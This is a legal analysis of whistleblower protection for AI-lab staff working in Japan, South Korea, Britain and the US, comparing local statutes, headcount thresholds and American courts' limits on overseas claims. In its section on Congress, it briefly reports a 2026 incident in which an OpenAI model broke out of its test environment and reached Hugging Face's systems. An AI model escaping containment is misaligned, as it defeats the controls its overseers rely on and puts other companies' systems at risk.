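Japan's legislature amended the Whistleblower Protection Act in June 2025. The amendment took effect on 1 December 2026, a date set by cabinet order (Watanabe, 2026, *改正公益通報者保護法の指針・指針解説を踏まえた実務対応*). The Consumer Affairs Agency revised its guidelines for employers in March 2026 to prepare for the change (Baker McKenzie, 2026, *Japan 2026 Guidelines Update for Whistleblower Protection Act*). No court has yet had time to interpret the new rules, and someone who reported before December may have to rely on the old ones.

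The most important change is to the burden of proof. A dismissal for making a protected report was already void, but the worker had to prove that the report was the reason. Now, if the employer dismisses or disciplines her within a year of the report, a court presumes that the report was the reason unless the employer proves otherwise. For a report to a regulator or newspaper, the year starts when the employer learns of it, according to an official outline published by Japanese Law Translation. For example, if she writes to the privacy regulator on 10 December 2026 and the company finds out on 1 March 2027, the presumption covers a dismissal until the end of February 2028.

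The presumption covers only dismissal and discipline, which means a sanction under the company's work rules or the employee's contract, such as a formal warning or a pay cut. The Act also forbids managers to retaliate by giving an employee a poor performance rating, taking her off the safety team or leaving her with nothing to do, but in those cases she has to prove that they did it because of her report. The amendment therefore does less for AI staff who expect subtle retaliation than for those who expect dismissal.

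Dismissing or disciplining someone for a protected report is also now a crime. An individual faces up to six months in prison or a fine of up to 300,000 yen, and a company faces a fine of up to 30 million yen. These fines are trivial for a large AI company. A criminal investigation might worry its managers more, including a manager in San Francisco who orders a dismissal that takes effect in Tokyo. Prosecutors could fairly argue that at least part of that offence happened in Japan, but might struggle to bring the manager there.

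Under the amendment, employers may no longer try to identify a whistleblower, or ask workers to agree not to make protected reports, unless they have a good reason. Any such agreement is void. This matters in the AI industry, where confidentiality agreements are common, but like the rest of the Act, it covers only reports about breaches of listed laws. An agreement not to tell the privacy regulator about a breach of privacy law is void, but the amendment does not affect an agreement not to discuss a failed safety test that broke no listed law.

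Contractors have gained some protection too. A freelance tester can now make a protected report, and the company may not end her contract or cut her fees because of it, but she does not get the one-year presumption. An agency worker placed at the AI company can also report it. If the company cancels its contract with the agency because of her report, the cancellation is void.

The ban on retaliation applies to companies of any size, but only businesses with more than 300 regular workers must set up an internal reporting system. Smaller ones have to make an effort to set one up. The handbook's basic questions do not cover whether an American company with 50 people in Tokyo and thousands elsewhere has to count all of them toward the 300. If the Tokyo staff work for a separate subsidiary, it is natural to count only the subsidiary's workers.

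### The researcher in Tokyo

Suppose the researcher works for a Japanese subsidiary and has the same pay and shares as in London. She tells her manager about the failed tests, and the subsidiary dismisses her.

If nobody broke a listed law, the Whistleblower Protection Act does not protect her report. She gets no presumption, and her manager has committed no crime under the Act. She can still challenge the dismissal under article 16 of the Labour Contract Act, which makes a dismissal void if it lacks objectively reasonable grounds and is not acceptable by the standards of society. According to the handbook, this general rule can protect people whose reports fall outside the whistleblower statute.

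Japanese courts protected whistleblowers in this way before the statute existed. In 2003, a branch of the Osaka District Court ruled in favour of staff at a consumer cooperative who had anonymously accused its leaders of using the organisation for private gain. The court considered whether the accusations were true or the staff had good reason to believe them, whether the staff were acting in the public interest, how important the matter was to the organisation, and whether the staff's methods were acceptable. It ruled for the staff even though they had taken internal documents without permission.

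The researcher would do well on most of these points because she has the test results and told only her manager. The company would need a convincing reason for dismissing her, and her being difficult about a release would not be one. Her position would be weaker if she had given the results to a newspaper.

If she wins, the dismissal has no legal effect, so she is still an employee and the company owes her wages for the whole dispute. Over 18 months, that would be £225,000 on her £150,000 salary, although the company can deduct part of what she earned elsewhere. If her £400,000 of shares vest evenly over four years, £150,000 of them would have become hers in the same period. She can argue that she met the requirement to stay employed, because in law she never left. The parent may reply that only days she worked count under the share agreement.

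Suppose the company offers the same model in Japan, and the failed test showed that it reveals Japanese patients' medical histories. That could breach privacy law. If the company also advertises to Japanese consumers that the model passed every safety test, it could breach the law on misleading advertising. Both laws are on the list. It doesn't matter that engineers trained the model in California, provided the Japanese law applies to what the company did with the information or told its customers.

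She would then have the presumption, so the company would have to prove that it dismissed her for another reason. To get it, she needs to report the listed breach as well as the failed test. "The model failed its privacy test" may be too vague. "We are advertising in Japan that it passed, and it didn't" is much better. She doesn't need to quote Japanese advertising law, but her report should include the facts that make the conduct unlawful.

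Her protection is less clear if she is wrong about the law. For an internal report, the Act requires only that she thinks there is a reportable fact, which is an easy test to meet if her mistake is about the facts. But if she honestly believes that Japanese law forbids the release of any model that fails a safety test, the company can reply that what she described could never be a reportable fact. She has no authority as helpful as Babula, the British case on mistakes about the law. If she lost on this point, she could still rely on Article 16.

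### Governing law and courts in South Korea

South Korea's revised Private International Law Act took effect in July 2022. Under article 48, choosing foreign law in an employment contract cannot deprive an employee of the protection she has under the mandatory rules of the country where she habitually works. Unlike in Japan, she doesn't have to tell her employer that she wants those rules to apply. If she doesn't habitually work in any one country, the relevant country is the one where the office that hired her is located.

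Article 43 lets an employee sue her employer in South Korea if she habitually works there or last habitually worked there. An agreement to use another country's courts binds her only if it was made after the dispute arose or if it gives her an additional court to sue in. A clause in her original contract that sends every dispute to San Francisco therefore fails in Seoul, as it does in Tokyo. She is much better off in either country than in Ontario, where she would have to persuade a judge not to enforce the clause.

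However, the mandatory rules of Korean employment law protect her only where they apply to an office like hers, and the most valuable rule does not apply to very small workplaces.

### Four employees in Seoul and 3,000 elsewhere

Article 23 of South Korea's Labour Standards Act forbids employers to dismiss employees without just cause, and article 28 lets a dismissed employee seek a remedy from a labour relations commission. Under article 11, these provisions cover only businesses or workplaces that regularly employ at least five people. American AI companies have far more than five employees, but a new office in Seoul, such as the one Anthropic opened in June 2026, may not.

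On 25 October 2024, in decision 2023Du46074, South Korea's Supreme Court counted only a company's staff in South Korea when deciding whether an employee was protected against dismissal without just cause. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes the employee as a Korean who worked for a company with its headquarters in the United States. The company had no other employees in South Korea. asialaw's *Korean Labor Law Update* reports that the employee argued the company had no just cause for the dismissal. The claim failed, although the company had more than enough staff worldwide for the protection to apply.

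Mondaq's *Why Headcounts Matter* summarises the court's two main reasons. First, the Act applies to a "business or workplace", which the court understood as the employer's actual activity inside South Korea. Second, employees in other countries work under those countries' employment laws, so it would be odd to count them when deciding whether the Korean law applies.

The second reason makes sense as a matter of territorial reach, but the result does not fit the exemption's purpose very well. South Korea's Constitutional Court has upheld the threshold partly because very small businesses may be unable to afford compliance with the full Act, but an American company worth billions of dollars can afford it easily. The Supreme Court's rule is simple to apply, though, because a worker can usually find out how many colleagues she has in Seoul, while she might not know how many people the company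 employs in Brazil.

Consider an AI company with four employees in Seoul and 3,000 elsewhere. The relevant number is four. The company can dismiss the Seoul researcher without just cause, and she cannot take an unfair dismissal claim to the commission. If it hires a fifth person in Seoul before dismissing her, all five have protection. A colleague visiting from San Francisco for a fortnight probably doesn't count, because Korean employment law does not govern his job. One who has moved to Seoul for several years probably does. (Both of these are inferences from the court's reasoning.)

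The number can change during the month before a dismissal, so the government has a formula. It adds up the number of employees on each working day and divides by the number of working days. Suppose the office had five employees for 12 days and four for the other eight:

(12 × 5 + 8 × 4) ÷ 20 = 4.6

This is below five, but the Act still applies because the office fell below the threshold on fewer than half of the days. So a company cannot avoid the Act by letting one person go a week before it dismisses the researcher.

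A second ruling on the same day may help her more. According to HRD's *South Korea Supreme Court provides clarity on interpretation of 'business and workplace'*, the Supreme Court treated two legally separate businesses as one workplace because they went beyond ordinary cooperation and the same parent managed and controlled them. Asia Business Daily's *Korean Company Jointly Operated with Foreign Firm... Employee Dismissal Unfair* reports that one business had three regular employees when it dismissed a worker and closed, and the other's Korean sales office had six, making nine in total. The closure was really a reorganisation, and the dismissal was unfair.

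If the AI company has a four-person research subsidiary in Seoul and a three-person sales office, the researcher can argue that their staff should be counted together, as seven employees. A shared parent company is not enough, so she would need evidence such as one manager running both teams, staff moving between them, or shared budgets and offices. Many technology companies work this way, but two teams that rarely deal with each other might still be counted separately.

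If her workplace falls below the threshold, she is entitled to little more than 30 days' notice or pay instead, about £12,300 on her salary, and the severance pay that South Korean employees generally earn after a year. An early hire in Seoul would be wise to negotiate a contract that allows dismissal only for specified reasons before she joins. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that a small employer must keep to such a contract, and the term would restrict the company only if it wanted to dismiss her without a good reason. The government has also discussed extending the Act to smaller workplaces.

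### Which reports the Korean statute covers

The Public Interest Whistleblower Protection Act applies regardless of the size of the office. A researcher in a four-person office can have almost no protection against ordinary dismissal but strong protection against dismissal for a report, if the report concerns a law the Act covers.

In 2025, the Korean Act listed more than 470 laws. The conduct had to harm public health or safety, the environment, consumers, fair competition or a similar public interest, and it had to be punishable under a listed law, either as a crime or by an administrative sanction such as a fine or a correction order. Anyone could report any company, so the researcher would not have to show that the American parent was her employer or her employer's client. The Korean statute is much simpler than the Japanese one on this point.

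The list of laws covered by South Korea's whistleblower act has a serious gap because it leaves out the general Criminal Act, which covers ordinary fraud and embezzlement. If the company lied to a customer about a failed test, a worker in Tokyo could report it as a crime under Japan's Penal Code, but a worker in Seoul would need to find a more specific law that the lie broke, such as the one on misleading advertising.

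The list includes the Personal Information Protection Act, which South Korea has enforced against foreign AI companies. In July 2023, its privacy regulator fined OpenAI 3.6 million won for failing to promptly report a leak that affected 687 users there. The leak came from a fault in a service that OpenAI ran from the United States. If someone in Seoul had reported the leak, the report could have been protected wherever the fault occurred.

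The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is potentially far more useful. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the South Korean market or users in the country. It requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify, assess and reduce the models' risks. A company that released a model in South Korea after it failed its safety tests, without addressing the results, might well breach that duty. The regulator can order a company to correct a breach and fine it for disobeying, although the government has promised to hold back on fines for at least the first year.

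South Korea's whistleblower statute protects a report of this breach only if the AI Basic Act is on its list. The legislature passed the Act in December 2024, so the list at that time could not have included it, and new laws are not added automatically. The researcher should check the current list for the Act by name before she relies on it. If the Act is missing, the statute does not protect an employee in Seoul who reports a breach of it, even though the Act's safety rules apply to a laboratory in San Francisco.

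In Seoul, a protected report brings a presumption like Japan's, but it lasts two years rather than one. She can also ask the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission, a government body, to order her employer to take her back and pay her lost wages. But her report has to be more formal than in Tokyo. She normally needs to put her name, the facts and her evidence in writing, and an internal report should go to the head of the company or someone else who legally acts as the employer. Mentioning the problem to a colleague on the safety team is unlikely to be enough.

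### The researcher in Seoul

If the company broke no listed law, her protection depends on the size of the Seoul office. If the office has 30 employees, the company needs just cause to dismiss her, and an accurate report to her manager is not just cause. A commission can order the company to reinstate her with back pay. If the office has four employees, the company can dismiss her the day after her report, but she gets notice and severance.

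If the model reveals the medical records of people in South Korea, her report can be protected in both offices. This makes the biggest difference in the four-person office, where she goes from having almost no claim to being able to ask for her job back, even though only the legal problem she described has changed.

The table applies the two statutes to seven reports she might make. It assumes that she gives enough detail to the right person inside the company, and that both statutes allow reports about the person or company she accuses. The results are inferences, and the Korean ones use the list as it stood in 2025.

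| What she reports | Protected by the whistleblower statute in Tokyo? | Protected by the whistleblower statute in Seoul? |
|---|---|---|
| The model failed the company's own tests, but no law required it to pass | No | No |
| The parent broke California's SB 53 | No | No |
| American executives misled American investors | No | No |
| The company falsely advertises to local consumers that the model passed | Yes | Probably |
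| The model reveals local people's medical records | Probably | Probably |
| The company defrauded a local business customer | Yes, because the Penal Code is on the list | Only if it also broke a more specific listed law |
| The company broke the country's own AI law | No, because that law has no penalties | Only if the AI Basic Act is now on the list |

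## Whether American law protects staff outside the United States

American whistleblower statutes mostly protect people who work in the United States. If a researcher in Tokyo or Seoul reports that her employer's American parent company broke California's SB 53, the local whistleblower statute doesn't protect her, and American law usually doesn't either, even though the parent company, the model and the broken law are all American. An engineer in San Francisco may have a good claim, while a colleague in London who sent the same email about the same model has none.

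### The presumption against extraterritoriality

American courts assume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise, a rule known as the presumption against extraterritoriality. In *Daramola v. Oracle America, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, explained that the rule avoids friction with other countries and fits the fact that Congress usually has domestic problems in mind. The rule governs how courts read statutes and does not limit what Congress can do, so Congress could protect staff in London.

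Courts apply the presumption in two steps. A court first asks whether Congress has clearly said that the provision covers conduct abroad. If so, the claim can go ahead even if everything happened in another country. If not, the court identifies the provision's "focus", meaning the conduct it regulates or the people and interests it protects, and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus happened in the United States. If it did, the case is domestic, and if it did not, the claim fails, regardless of where other events happened.

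The second step decides most cases, and the result depends heavily on how the court describes the focus. In Morrison v National Australia Bank (2010), Australians who had bought the bank's shares in Australia sued over figures that its Florida subsidiary had allegedly manipulated. The Supreme Court held that the securities fraud rule focuses on buying and selling securities, which they had done in Australia. They would have had a domestic case if the focus had been the deception.

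The Supreme Court put the two steps in their present form in RJR Nabisco v European Community (2016), a case about an alleged money laundering scheme. It also found that a statute can pass the first step without expressly mentioning foreign conduct, though it thought such statutes would be rare. The racketeering statute in that case reached some crimes abroad because it incorporates other criminal laws that plainly apply there.

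Abitron v Hetronic (2023) made the second step stricter. Hetronic, an American maker of remote controls for construction machinery, had won about $96 million from European companies that used its trademarks, mostly for sales outside the United States. The Supreme Court set the judgment aside because the law covered only trademark use in the United States, even if use abroad caused harm there. An AI whistleblower abroad would therefore probably lose if her only argument was that the model endangered Americans, though no court has applied Abitron to such a case.

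### Fraud statutes and overseas staff

The two federal statutes that whistleblowers abroad have relied on most are about fraud. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the energy company Enron silenced employees who tried to report its accounting. It protects employees of companies with publicly registered securities who report suspected fraud or breaches of securities law to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report breaches of securities law to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In Digital Realty v Somers (2018), the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank does not protect an employee who has told only her manager.

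Neither statute covers a report that is only about safety. The researcher would also have to report that the company misled its investors about the failed tests.

Four appeals court decisions before Daramola show how overseas staff have fared. The first was Carnero v Boston Scientific (2006). Mr Carnero, an Argentine, worked for the company's subsidiaries in Argentina and Brazil under a contract governed by Argentine law. He often travelled to Massachusetts to meet his supervisors, and said that the parent company's staff there closely controlled his work. The court still held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect him.

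Mr Villanueva worked in Colombia for an affiliate of Core Laboratories, an oil services company, and reported a scheme to avoid Colombian tax. In 2014 the appeals court rejected his claim without deciding whether Sarbanes-Oxley applied abroad. It did so because he had reported a breach of Colombian law, and the statute covers only reports about certain American laws. For the same reason, Sarbanes-Oxley would not protect even an engineer in San Francisco who reported only that her company broke South Korea's AI Basic Act.

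Liu v Siemens, also from 2014, was about Dodd-Frank. Mr Liu lived in Taiwan and worked for the Chinese subsidiary of a German company whose shares were listed in New York. The court considered his case foreign by any reasonable definition, so it didn't need to identify the statute's focus.

Mr Garvey had much stronger American connections. He was a US citizen who worked for the bank Morgan Stanley, first in Tokyo and then in Hong Kong. He told superiors in New York about suspected breaches of American securities law that affected American markets, and he flew there to help with the investigation. He claimed that people in the United States had organised the retaliation that drove him to resign. The court for the District of Columbia nevertheless ruled against him in 2022. It held that Sarbanes-Oxley focuses on protecting employees from retaliation at work, so its application depends on where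 the employee works and the terms of the employment contract. Mr Garvey's employer was a Hong Kong subsidiary, and Hong Kong law governed his contract.

One part of Sarbanes-Oxley does apply abroad. It makes it a crime to harm someone's livelihood in retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence, and Congress expressly extended that rule to conduct outside the country. A researcher in London who spoke to the FBI could ask American prosecutors to bring charges under it, but she could not use it to claim compensation. Courts have also treated it as evidence that the section on employees' claims does not apply abroad, because Congress did not expressly extend that section to foreign conduct.

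### The Oracle project manager in Montreal

Tayo Daramola's case most closely resembles the position of AI staff abroad. Daramola, a Canadian, lived in Montreal and worked remotely for Oracle Canada, a subsidiary of the Californian software company Oracle. His contract specified Canadian law. In July 2017 he became lead project manager for an online shop that Oracle was setting up for university bookstores in Texas, Utah and Washington.

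He came to believe the product was a fraud on its customers, because Oracle could not deliver the promised features at the agreed price. He reported this to Oracle America, another company in the group, and to the SEC. Oracle removed him as project manager. His American supervisor offered him another project on the same product, then withdrew the offer when he again refused to take part in fraud, and lowered his performance rating. Mr Daramola sent his resignation letter to Oracle Canada's human resources staff in Montreal and copied his "U.S. manager".

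He sued Oracle America and several of its employees in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, under Sarbanes-Oxley, Dodd-Frank and California's own whistleblower law. Some claims failed before the court considered these statutes. In *Daramola v. Oracle America, Inc*, the court held that it lacked jurisdiction over four of the individuals, who lived and worked outside California and had done nothing relevant there. Their use of Oracle America's servers in California did not give the court jurisdiction. The judge also rejected the argument that belonging to the same corporate group made Oracle America Mr Daramola's employer. American courts treat a parent and its subsidiary as separate companies, and he had given no facts that would justify ignoring the distinction.

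The remaining defendants could not object to being sued in California, so they argued that the statutes did not apply in Montreal. The judge agreed in June 2022, and the appeals court upheld the decision in February 2024.

At the first step, the appeals judges noted that every court to consider the question had found that the two statutes' rules on retaliation don't apply abroad. At the second, they compared the job's ties to the United States and Canada. Mr Daramola had American supervisors, colleagues and customers, submitted his hours to Oracle America and regularly used its servers in California. But he lived in Canada and worked for a Canadian company under Canadian law, and the court thought these basic facts outweighed the rest.

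The judges in *Daramola v. Oracle America, Inc* found the argument based on the use of American servers especially weak. So much of the world's internet traffic passes through the United States that, if logging in to a server there were enough, the presumption would have almost no effect. AI staff might otherwise have relied on this argument. A researcher in London may spend all day running experiments on the parent company's computers in Texas or Oregon, but the court would probably treat that as work done in London with American equipment.

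### The Labor Department's test

An employee who wants to use Sarbanes-Oxley must first complain to the US Department of Labor, whose Administrative Review Board hears appeals. The Board's test is simpler than the courts'. In Hu v PTC (2019), about a software company's employee in China, the Board held that the key fact is the employee's permanent or principal place of work. If that is abroad, the claim is foreign, even if the misconduct happened in the United States and affected American markets, and a manager in the United States decided on the retaliation.

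The London researcher would argue mostly that the parent company trained the model in America, misled American investors and perhaps ordered her dismissal from San Francisco. The Board would consider none of this sufficient for American law to protect her.

Two years earlier, in Blanchard v Exelis Systems, the Board had allowed a claim by a man who worked for an American defence contractor at Bagram air base in Afghanistan. His position was quite like that of Mr Lawson, the British security supervisor on Ascension Island, whom the House of Lords protected because he worked in what was practically a British enclave. But the Board disavowed Blanchard's reasoning about territorial reach when it decided Hu, so the judge in Mr Daramola's case refused to rely on Blanchard. Even if the reasoning had survived, staff at an office near King's Cross would find it hard to argue that they worked in an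 American enclave.

### What the courts have left open

The appeals courts have not ruled out every overseas claim. In Garvey, the judges said that an employee abroad and the American parent might be "so intertwined" that applying the statute would count as domestic, and the judges in Mr Daramola's case agreed. Neither court described such a relationship, but it must be closer than working full time for American customers under American supervisors, because Mr Daramola did that.

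An engineer in London would probably have the strongest claim if the American parent employed her directly under a contract governed by Californian law. She would not have the foreign employer and foreign contract that defeated Mr Garvey's and Mr Daramola's claims. She would probably still lose before the Labor Department because she works in London, but a court that also weighs the contract could decide differently. An employee of the British subsidiary would have a weaker claim, although holding shares in the parent and taking daily instructions from its managers would help her somewhat.

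The focus of Dodd-Frank is also unsettled in the Ninth Circuit. Mr Daramola did not argue that it differed from that of Sarbanes-Oxley, so the judges assumed for his case that it was the same. Someone else could argue that Dodd-Frank focuses on getting information to the SEC, which she did by sending a report to Washington. The statute's design gives this some support, since it also pays rewards to people whose tips lead to penalties. But the rule she needs is about dismissing and harassing employees, and courts are supposed to look at the particular rule rather than the whole Act, so she would more likely lose than win.

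### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic, which McIntyre describes as the first major AI company to go public, began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Sarbanes-Oxley generally didn't cover Anthropic before it registered its shares, so an engineer it dismissed in San Francisco in early 2026 for telling her manager about a fraud on investors probably had no claim under that Act. An engineer dismissed there for the same reason now would have a claim. She wouldn't need to contact the SEC first, which Dodd-Frank requires.

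The Act also covers subsidiaries whose finances appear in the listed parent's consolidated accounts. Staff of Anthropic's British company still did not gain the same protection in November, because the Act doesn't protect every employee of a covered company. It did not protect Mr Garvey or Mr Daramola, although Morgan Stanley and Oracle were both listed when the two men complained. In Liu, the court held that a New York listing alone was too slight a connection to bring a foreign employee within Dodd-Frank.

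Google DeepMind's London staff have been in this position for years, because their parent, Alphabet, is also on the Nasdaq. Microsoft and Meta are listed too. OpenAI is not, though McIntyre reports that it is expected to list in 2027. Cohere, a Toronto AI company, plans to go public when the market is favourable. If it chooses an American exchange, its staff in the United States could gain protection under Sarbanes-Oxley, but protection for its Toronto staff would still depend mainly on where they work.

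The listing may help the London researcher more in Britain than in America. A listed company has to make regular public disclosures, and it breaches American securities law if it misleads shareholders in them. Suppose Anthropic told shareholders that a model had passed tests it had failed, and she reported this to her manager. British law lets her report it because it is a breach of a legal obligation, even though the obligation is American. Securities law also forbids a private company to defraud its investors, but a listed company makes far more public statements that she can compare with the test results.

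### California and New York

Several American states have their own whistleblower laws, which can cover reports unrelated to investors. California's are the most important because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. In June 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold) called the state's general whistleblower statute the most important protection that staff at the leading AI companies had, but noted that it covers only reports of lawbreaking. California's governor then signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

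| State law | Whom it protects | What she can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate |
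| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees generally | A breach of federal, state or local law | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees and some contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body |

SB 53 protects a narrow group. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities should qualify, but an engineer who installs them for customers probably doesn't, even if she is the first to notice a problem. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, also criticise the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires the possibility of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. That criticism is fair, but the law also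 protects reports of breaches of SB 53 itself, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the published framework included the failed tests and did not allow a release after a failure, the researcher could report a breach without alleging a catastrophic risk.

Her location is a bigger obstacle. SB 53 defines a covered employee by her duties and doesn't mention where she works. But Californian courts have their own presumption that the state's laws do not apply to events outside it. Sullivan v Oracle (2011) concerned three instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona and sometimes came to California to teach customers to use Oracle's software. California's Supreme Court held that the state's overtime rules covered the full days and weeks they worked in California. It refused to apply the state's unfair competition law to overtime they had worked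 in other states, although their employer was Californian.

In Ward v United Airlines (2020), a case about pilots and flight attendants, the same court held that California's rules on payslips protect someone who does most of her work in the state, or who is based there and does not work mainly in any one state. The House of Lords took a similar approach to Mr Crofts, the Cathay Pacific pilot based at Heathrow. The California court warned that the test can vary with the statute, so neither of its decisions settles who can bring a whistleblower claim, but both look mainly at where the employee does her job.

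Mr Daramola's claim under section 1102.5 failed for the same reason as his federal claims. The judges relied on a 2020 decision that California's employment laws don't cover a non-resident's work outside the state, even if the work is about people and activities in California. The London researcher's work on a San Francisco model closely fits that description, so section 1102.5 may not protect the researcher either.

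If a manager in San Francisco decided to dismiss the London researcher, she could argue that the retaliation took place in California. This argument was mostly unavailable to Mr Daramola because most of the key events in his case happened outside the state. She could cite Diamond Multimedia v Superior Court (1999), which allowed investors from outside California to sue under the state's securities law because the company had allegedly manipulated its share price from California. The court looked at where the conduct that created the liability took place. The company would reply that the dismissal took effect in London, where it ended a British job. That seems to me the better reading of employment cases, but her argument is worth making if she can prove who made the decision.

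New York's section 740 is the most useful of the three for a worker who fears a danger that is neither illegal nor catastrophic, but it has the same limit. In Hoffman v Parade Publications (2010), New York's highest court held that the state's discrimination laws did not protect a man in Atlanta whose managers had decided in New York to dismiss him, because he felt its effects in Georgia. Courts would probably treat a whistleblower in London the same way.

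SB 53 may help the London researcher more in a London tribunal than in a Californian court, because she can report a breach of it under British law.

### The proposals in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill from Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues, would specifically protect AI workers who report a breach of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would also cover reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. An employee who won her case would get her job back and double back pay.

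Sayidali and colleagues explain why the part about danger matters with an incident from 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They consider an employee who had seen the risk and warned the government beforehand. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected her, but the bill probably would have.

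The bill would at least cover a London researcher if she worked in San Francisco, but it does not say where an employee must work. It defines an employer as anyone in a business "affecting commerce" who pays a person for work, and the company might dispute many parts of that definition before raising location. The researcher could argue that the American parent is her employer because it pays her in shares for work on its models. That would establish who her employer is, but not whether the bill protects her in London.

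The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in EEOC v Arabian American Oil (1991). Ali Boureslan, an American citizen, said that his employer had discriminated against him in Saudi Arabia. The discrimination statute defined commerce broadly, mentioning places outside the states, but the Court held that such general wording did not show clearly enough that Congress meant the statute to apply abroad. If Congress passed the AI bill as it stands, courts would very likely confine it to domestic cases.

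Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and it went to a Senate committee the same day. A year later, BillTrack50 still listed that as its last action. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June shows that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons then submitted an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", meaning that senators could take it up later. Sayidali and colleagues call the amendment's protections nearly identical to those of the original bill, so it is unlikely to do more for staff abroad.

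The third proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Its whistleblower section uses almost the same definition of employer and doesn't mention the place of work either. A summary from Trahan's office, *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), says the aim is to turn the leading state rules into "nationwide standards", which also suggests the sponsors were thinking of workers in the United States.

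The draft protects a narrower range of reports. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes it as covering breaches of federal law on AI, and doesn't mention dangers that break no law. The draft's text is slightly broader, because it also covers disclosures described in two paragraphs of the law on federal employees, one of which includes substantial and specific dangers. But Congress wrote those paragraphs for government staff, and it's unclear how much they would protect a researcher at a private company.

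The draft would also bar states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the bar would last three years and cover the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but not laws of general application. Employees might therefore lose SB 53's protection, while section 1102.5 and section 740 should still apply.

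In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's provisions on audits and transparency as a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. On 3 August 2026, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list, showed only one enacted law, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

### Whether Congress should protect staff abroad

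Bullock and Arnold point out that the people who helped create a model are often the only ones with enough information to identify its risks, which is an argument for protecting staff outside the United States too. If one of Anthropic's safety researchers in London finds that a model can help attack American power stations, the American government needs to hear about it just as much as if she worked in San Francisco. The present rule also gives a company some reason to do its most sensitive testing in a country with weak whistleblower law, though there is no evidence that any AI company has chosen an office for that reason.

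The argument against applying American law abroad is that other countries have their own employment laws. An American order to reinstate someone in Seoul could contradict a decision of the Korean labour relations commission, and an employee might recover the same lost wages twice. Americans would presumably object if Chinese law governed dismissals at a Chinese company's office in California. Lord Justice Underhill had a similar concern when he refused to extend British whistleblower law to everyone whose manager was in Britain.

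American and French rules on whistleblowing have already conflicted once. In 2005, France's data protection authority refused to approve anonymous reporting hotlines that the French subsidiaries of McDonald's and another American group had planned in order to comply with Sarbanes-Oxley. It thought the hotlines would make it too easy to accuse colleagues falsely. The authority later allowed such hotlines under certain conditions.

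A ban on retaliation should conflict with foreign law less often than a hotline requirement does. Foreign laws rarely require an employer to punish a whistleblower, so a company can usually comply with both countries' laws by not retaliating. A more likely problem is that a whistleblower is compensated twice for the same loss, but a statute can require courts to deduct what she has already received.

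Congress could also copy its own change to the discrimination statute. Within months of Mr Boureslan's defeat, it extended the statute to American citizens who work abroad for American companies or for foreign companies controlled by American ones. An employer has a defence if compliance would break the law of the country where the employee works. A similar rule for AI would need to cover non-citizens too, since many of the researchers in London, Tokyo and Seoul are not American.

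AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, proposed in July 2026 that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act should cover everyone who has access to a system under a written agreement. That would include many employees of subsidiaries, but the proposal does not extend the Act to work abroad, so the presumption against extraterritoriality would still defeat most of their claims.

### The researcher in London, and then in San Francisco

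Suppose first that the researcher stays in London and tells her manager about the failed tests and a false statement to investors. Dodd-Frank doesn't cover her because she hasn't told the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley covers the kind of report she made if the parent is listed, but she would almost certainly lose because she works in London for a British company under English law. Her Californian claims are only slightly stronger and depend on showing that someone in San Francisco decided to dismiss her, so she should concentrate on her British claim.

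Suppose the company then sends her to San Francisco for a year. She keeps her contract with the British subsidiary, but rents a flat in the city and works under the parent's managers in its office. She makes the same report there, and the subsidiary dismisses her in the sixth month.

She now has a reasonable claim under Sarbanes-Oxley. In the cases that employees lost, both the place of work and the contract were foreign, so the courts did not have to decide which counts for more. She worked in California under an English contract. The company will argue that her permanent place of work was still London and that San Francisco was a temporary posting. She can answer that she was living and working in the United States when she lost her job, which is what should matter under a law about retaliation at work. That is a good answer because she spent a year in San Francisco, rather than visiting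 for a fortnight.

California's laws probably protect her too, because she made the report, did the work and lost the job there. Under SB 53 she may have to show that she counts as an employee of the parent, which developed the model, as well as of the subsidiary. Instructions from the parent's managers would help her show this. If the parent had put her on its own payroll for the year, she could avoid that dispute, but her connection with Britain would be weaker.

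She probably still has her British protection because, like the researcher on a temporary posting to Tokyo, she has a British employer and a return date. She may therefore have claims in both countries, unlike almost everyone else in these examples, but she can't expect to recover the same lost salary twice.

The company could try to avoid the American claims by bringing her back to London before dismissing her, much as Mr Fuller's employer recalled him to the United States before ending his employment. The dismissal would then take place in Britain, even though she made her report in San Francisco. But if the company cut her secondment short because of the report, the recall was itself retaliation, and it happened while she was working in California.

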